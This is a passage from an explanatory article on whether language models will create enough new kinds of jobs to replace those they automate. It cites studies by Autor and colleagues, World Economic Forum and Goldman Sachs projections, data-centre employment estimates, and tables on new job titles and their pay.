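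Augmenting inventions seem to have become less helpful to employment and automating ones more harmful, which agrees with Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding. But the researchers warn that their measures are too new to establish the trend with confidence.

If language models follow the same pattern, their effect on new work will depend more on whether they let people offer new services than on how much time they save. The letting agency won't need a new kind of employee just because its letters take less time, but it might need one if AI made it practical to manage flats for owners abroad whose language nobody at the agency speaks.

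### Technology was only one source of new jobs

Many new job titles have little to do with any invention, so the history of new titles does not prove that technology creates most new jobs. These examples from the 2024 study include such titles as well as ones that came from inventions.

| Edition of the index | Linked to technology | Linked to tastes, incomes or population |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Airplane designer | Tattooer |
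| 1970 | Computer application engineer | Mental-health counsellor |
| 1990 | Circuit layout designer | Conference planner |
| 2018 | Cybersecurity analyst | Drama therapist |

In the 2026 paper, Autor and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the new titles. It labelled slightly more than half as linked to technology, and people who checked a sample agreed with 95% of the labels. But the technology-linked titles account for only a third of the people in new work, or about 6% of all workers. In 1950, such titles accounted for 46% of new work.

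Changes in demand explain some of the rest. The 2024 study found that shifts in the age and make-up of the population led to new titles in personal services and care, while competition from Chinese imports slowed the creation of new titles in the occupations it affected. Technology still contributes indirectly, even when the new job doesn't involve operating a machine, because higher productivity makes people richer and they can afford more tattoos and conferences.

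### The Forum's list of emerging roles

In its 2023 white paper, the World Economic Forum named five groups of jobs that language models could create:

- AI model and prompt engineers, including the people who design chips and supply power
- Interface and interaction designers, who adapt models to particular users and tasks
- AI content creators, who use models to produce articles, courses or film plots
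- Data curators and trainers, who check the quality of training data
- Ethics and governance specialists, who test models for harmful output and regulate their use

The World Economic Forum's *We often hear that AI will take our jobs* (2023) sorts the new jobs into "trainers", "explainers" and "sustainers". The white paper calls the list illustrative and doesn't estimate how many people would work in each group.

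The census index can't yet show what became of these roles, because it was last updated for 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Broader employment figures from 2026 give indirect evidence for some. The hardware part of the first group has done well. Lichtenberg reports that makers of fabricated metals and of computer and electronic products together added 6,500 American jobs in November, when total payrolls fell. But chip designers and power engineers are established occupations, so this growth is mostly in old jobs.

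The outlook for content creators and designers is worse. Goldman Sachs sees AI reducing employment in marketing and graphic design, where one would expect many of these new roles. Some people in these fields may well have new titles, but there will be fewer jobs if one person with a model produces what three used to.

Prompt engineering has probably become a small task within many occupations more than an occupation of its own. Autor and colleagues argue that expertise commands a good wage only if it is both necessary and scarce. Anyone who uses a chatbot needs to write prompts, but the skill is no longer scarce now that 45% of American workers use generative AI for their jobs. Models have also become better at handling badly worded requests, which leaves less for a specialist to do.

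National employment figures are too coarse to show whether the Forum was right about data curators and ethics specialists. Both jobs involve checking a model's inputs or outputs, and companies increasingly use other models to do this.

The Forum also expected new tasks within existing jobs. Customer service representatives, for example, would suggest improvements to the AI system, test it for bias and monitor data privacy. Some may now do this, but a company doesn't need all of its representatives to test its AI system, and customer service is one of the occupations where Goldman Sachs sees AI reducing employment.

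### Goldman Sachs's three routes to new jobs

In March 2026, Goldman Sachs described three ways, apart from building infrastructure, in which AI could create jobs. Employers will want more people with AI skills. New specialities will appear in fields such as healthcare, where earlier technologies also allowed people to specialise. And if AI makes people richer, they will spend more on services that were already technically possible.

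Only the second route necessarily involves new occupations. The first includes growth in existing ones, such as the data scientists in the official projections. For the third, the bank's example is the million Americans who work in pet care, nail salons, tutoring and athletic coaching, in occupations it says emerged over the past 30 years. These jobs fit the argument well because they didn't depend on a new invention. But a million jobs in 30 years is far fewer than the 15 million workers the bank expects AI to displace in ten. To absorb those workers, other new occupations would have to provide many more jobs, or old ones would have to grow.

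The clearest job growth from AI so far is in building data centres. In December 2026, Lichtenberg reported Goldman Sachs's estimate that construction jobs exposed to data centres had risen by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the trend in construction as a whole, up from the bank's estimate of 216,000 in March. The new figure is an estimate of extra employment, not a count of workers on building sites. It also can't be compared with the 208,000 layoffs that companies have blamed on AI, which is an incomplete count.

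Building data centres mostly creates more work for electricians, air-conditioning contractors and other established trades. This work is valuable to the people who get it, but it ends when the building is finished, so employment stays high only if companies keep starting new data centres. Local opposition could prevent that. Cameron's *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* cites a J.P. Morgan Asset Management count in which 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres in 2026 went against development.

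Goldman Sachs also expects the United States to need about 500,000 more workers by 2030 to meet growing demand for power. Those jobs may last longer, since power lines need maintenance after construction.

### Whether models will do the new tasks too

The historical argument assumes that people will be better than machines at enough of the new tasks. This was a safe assumption when each machine did one thing. After American cities introduced mechanical telephone switching between 1920 and 1940, the number of local operators fell by 50–80% within a decade. A former operator could still become a typist, since the switching equipment couldn't type. A language model that automates a clerk's letter writing may already be able to do the next office job the clerk applies for.

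The letting assistant's payslip checks have the same weakness. A language model can probably compare a payslip with a bank statement and flag the differences, so the agency might give it the new task from the start. The economist Daniel Susskind uses the term "task encroachment" for the possibility that machines take over an ever larger set of tasks. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that in an economic model of this kind, labour's share of income could eventually fall to zero.

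One reply is that people would still have a comparative advantage somewhere, because computing power is limited and firms would use it where it is worth most. People would then probably still have work, but it might not pay well. If a model can check a payslip for five cents, the agency won't pay the assistant much more than that for an equally good check. In the limiting case Autor and colleagues describe, competition drives wages down to the cost of the machines that could do the same work, and those wages may not be enough to live on.

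Much new work has never depended on people being technically better than machines. Tattooers and drama therapists have jobs partly because customers want a person. Two thirds of recent employment in new kinds of work has no clear link to technology. New jobs of this kind could keep appearing even if models can do nearly all office work, but they depend on customers with money to spend and tend to pay less than new technical jobs.

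The next table shows how much more people in new work earned than people in older kinds of work in 2011–2023. Autor and colleagues adjusted the estimates for occupation, industry, county and personal characteristics.

| Title introduced | All new work | Linked to technology | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1980 | −0.8% | about 0% | −1.3% |
| 1980–2000 | +1.6% | +4.0% | +0.9% |
| 2000–2018 | +4.8% | +9.6% | +3.1% |

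Older job titles pay no more than ordinary work, probably because other people have had time to learn the skills. If language models can learn a new speciality from the first people who practise it, or teach it to everyone else, the extra pay may disappear much sooner than it used to.

Jobs introduced over roughly five decades employ 18.3% of workers, or about 3.7% per decade. The equivalent figure for 1950 is 3.6%. Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace up to 9% of workers over a decade. If it displaced 9%, new kinds of jobs created at the historical pace would absorb fewer than half of them. This comparison is rough because displaced workers can also move into existing occupations, and new job titles don't gain workers at a steady rate. But it suggests that new kinds of jobs alone probably wouldn't employ all the displaced workers unless AI creates those jobs faster than earlier technologies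 did.

### Who gets the new jobs

Even if enough jobs appear, the people who lose work may not get them. In the 2026 paper, Autor and colleagues found that workers in new jobs are disproportionately under 30, well educated and urban. People with advanced degrees are 2.9 percentage points more likely to be in new work than high school graduates in the same occupation, industry and county. People who have done new work before are also more likely to do it again. Of those in new jobs in 1940, 19% were in new work again in 1950, compared with 7% of those who had been in older kinds of work.

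Displaced office workers may also be poorly suited to the jobs that employers most need to fill. Evan Tylenda, an analyst at Goldman Sachs, expects many of these to be either low-paid jobs, such as cleaning and home healthcare, or skilled technical jobs, such as installing power lines. A bookkeeper could start the first kind fairly soon, but probably for less money, and would have to retrain for the second.

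Some evidence suggests that workers can move into new jobs when demand is strong enough. During the Second World War, the US government paid for large factories in some counties and not in others. By 1950, the share of workers in new jobs was 0.35 percentage points higher in the counties with these factories, although there had been no difference in 1940. The new jobs didn't go only to newcomers, since people who had lived in these counties before the war were also about 0.4 percentage points more likely to enter new work. The effect is small compared with the 7% of all workers who were in new jobs.

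The factories offered many jobs to people without degrees, as was common for new work at the time. In 1950, production and clerical jobs made up more than 40% of new work for people with less than four years of college. They now make up less than a quarter, and health and personal services have each overtaken them. A clerk without a degree may therefore find new work most easily in care work or a nail salon, where language models are unlikely to replace workers soon but the pay is often lower.
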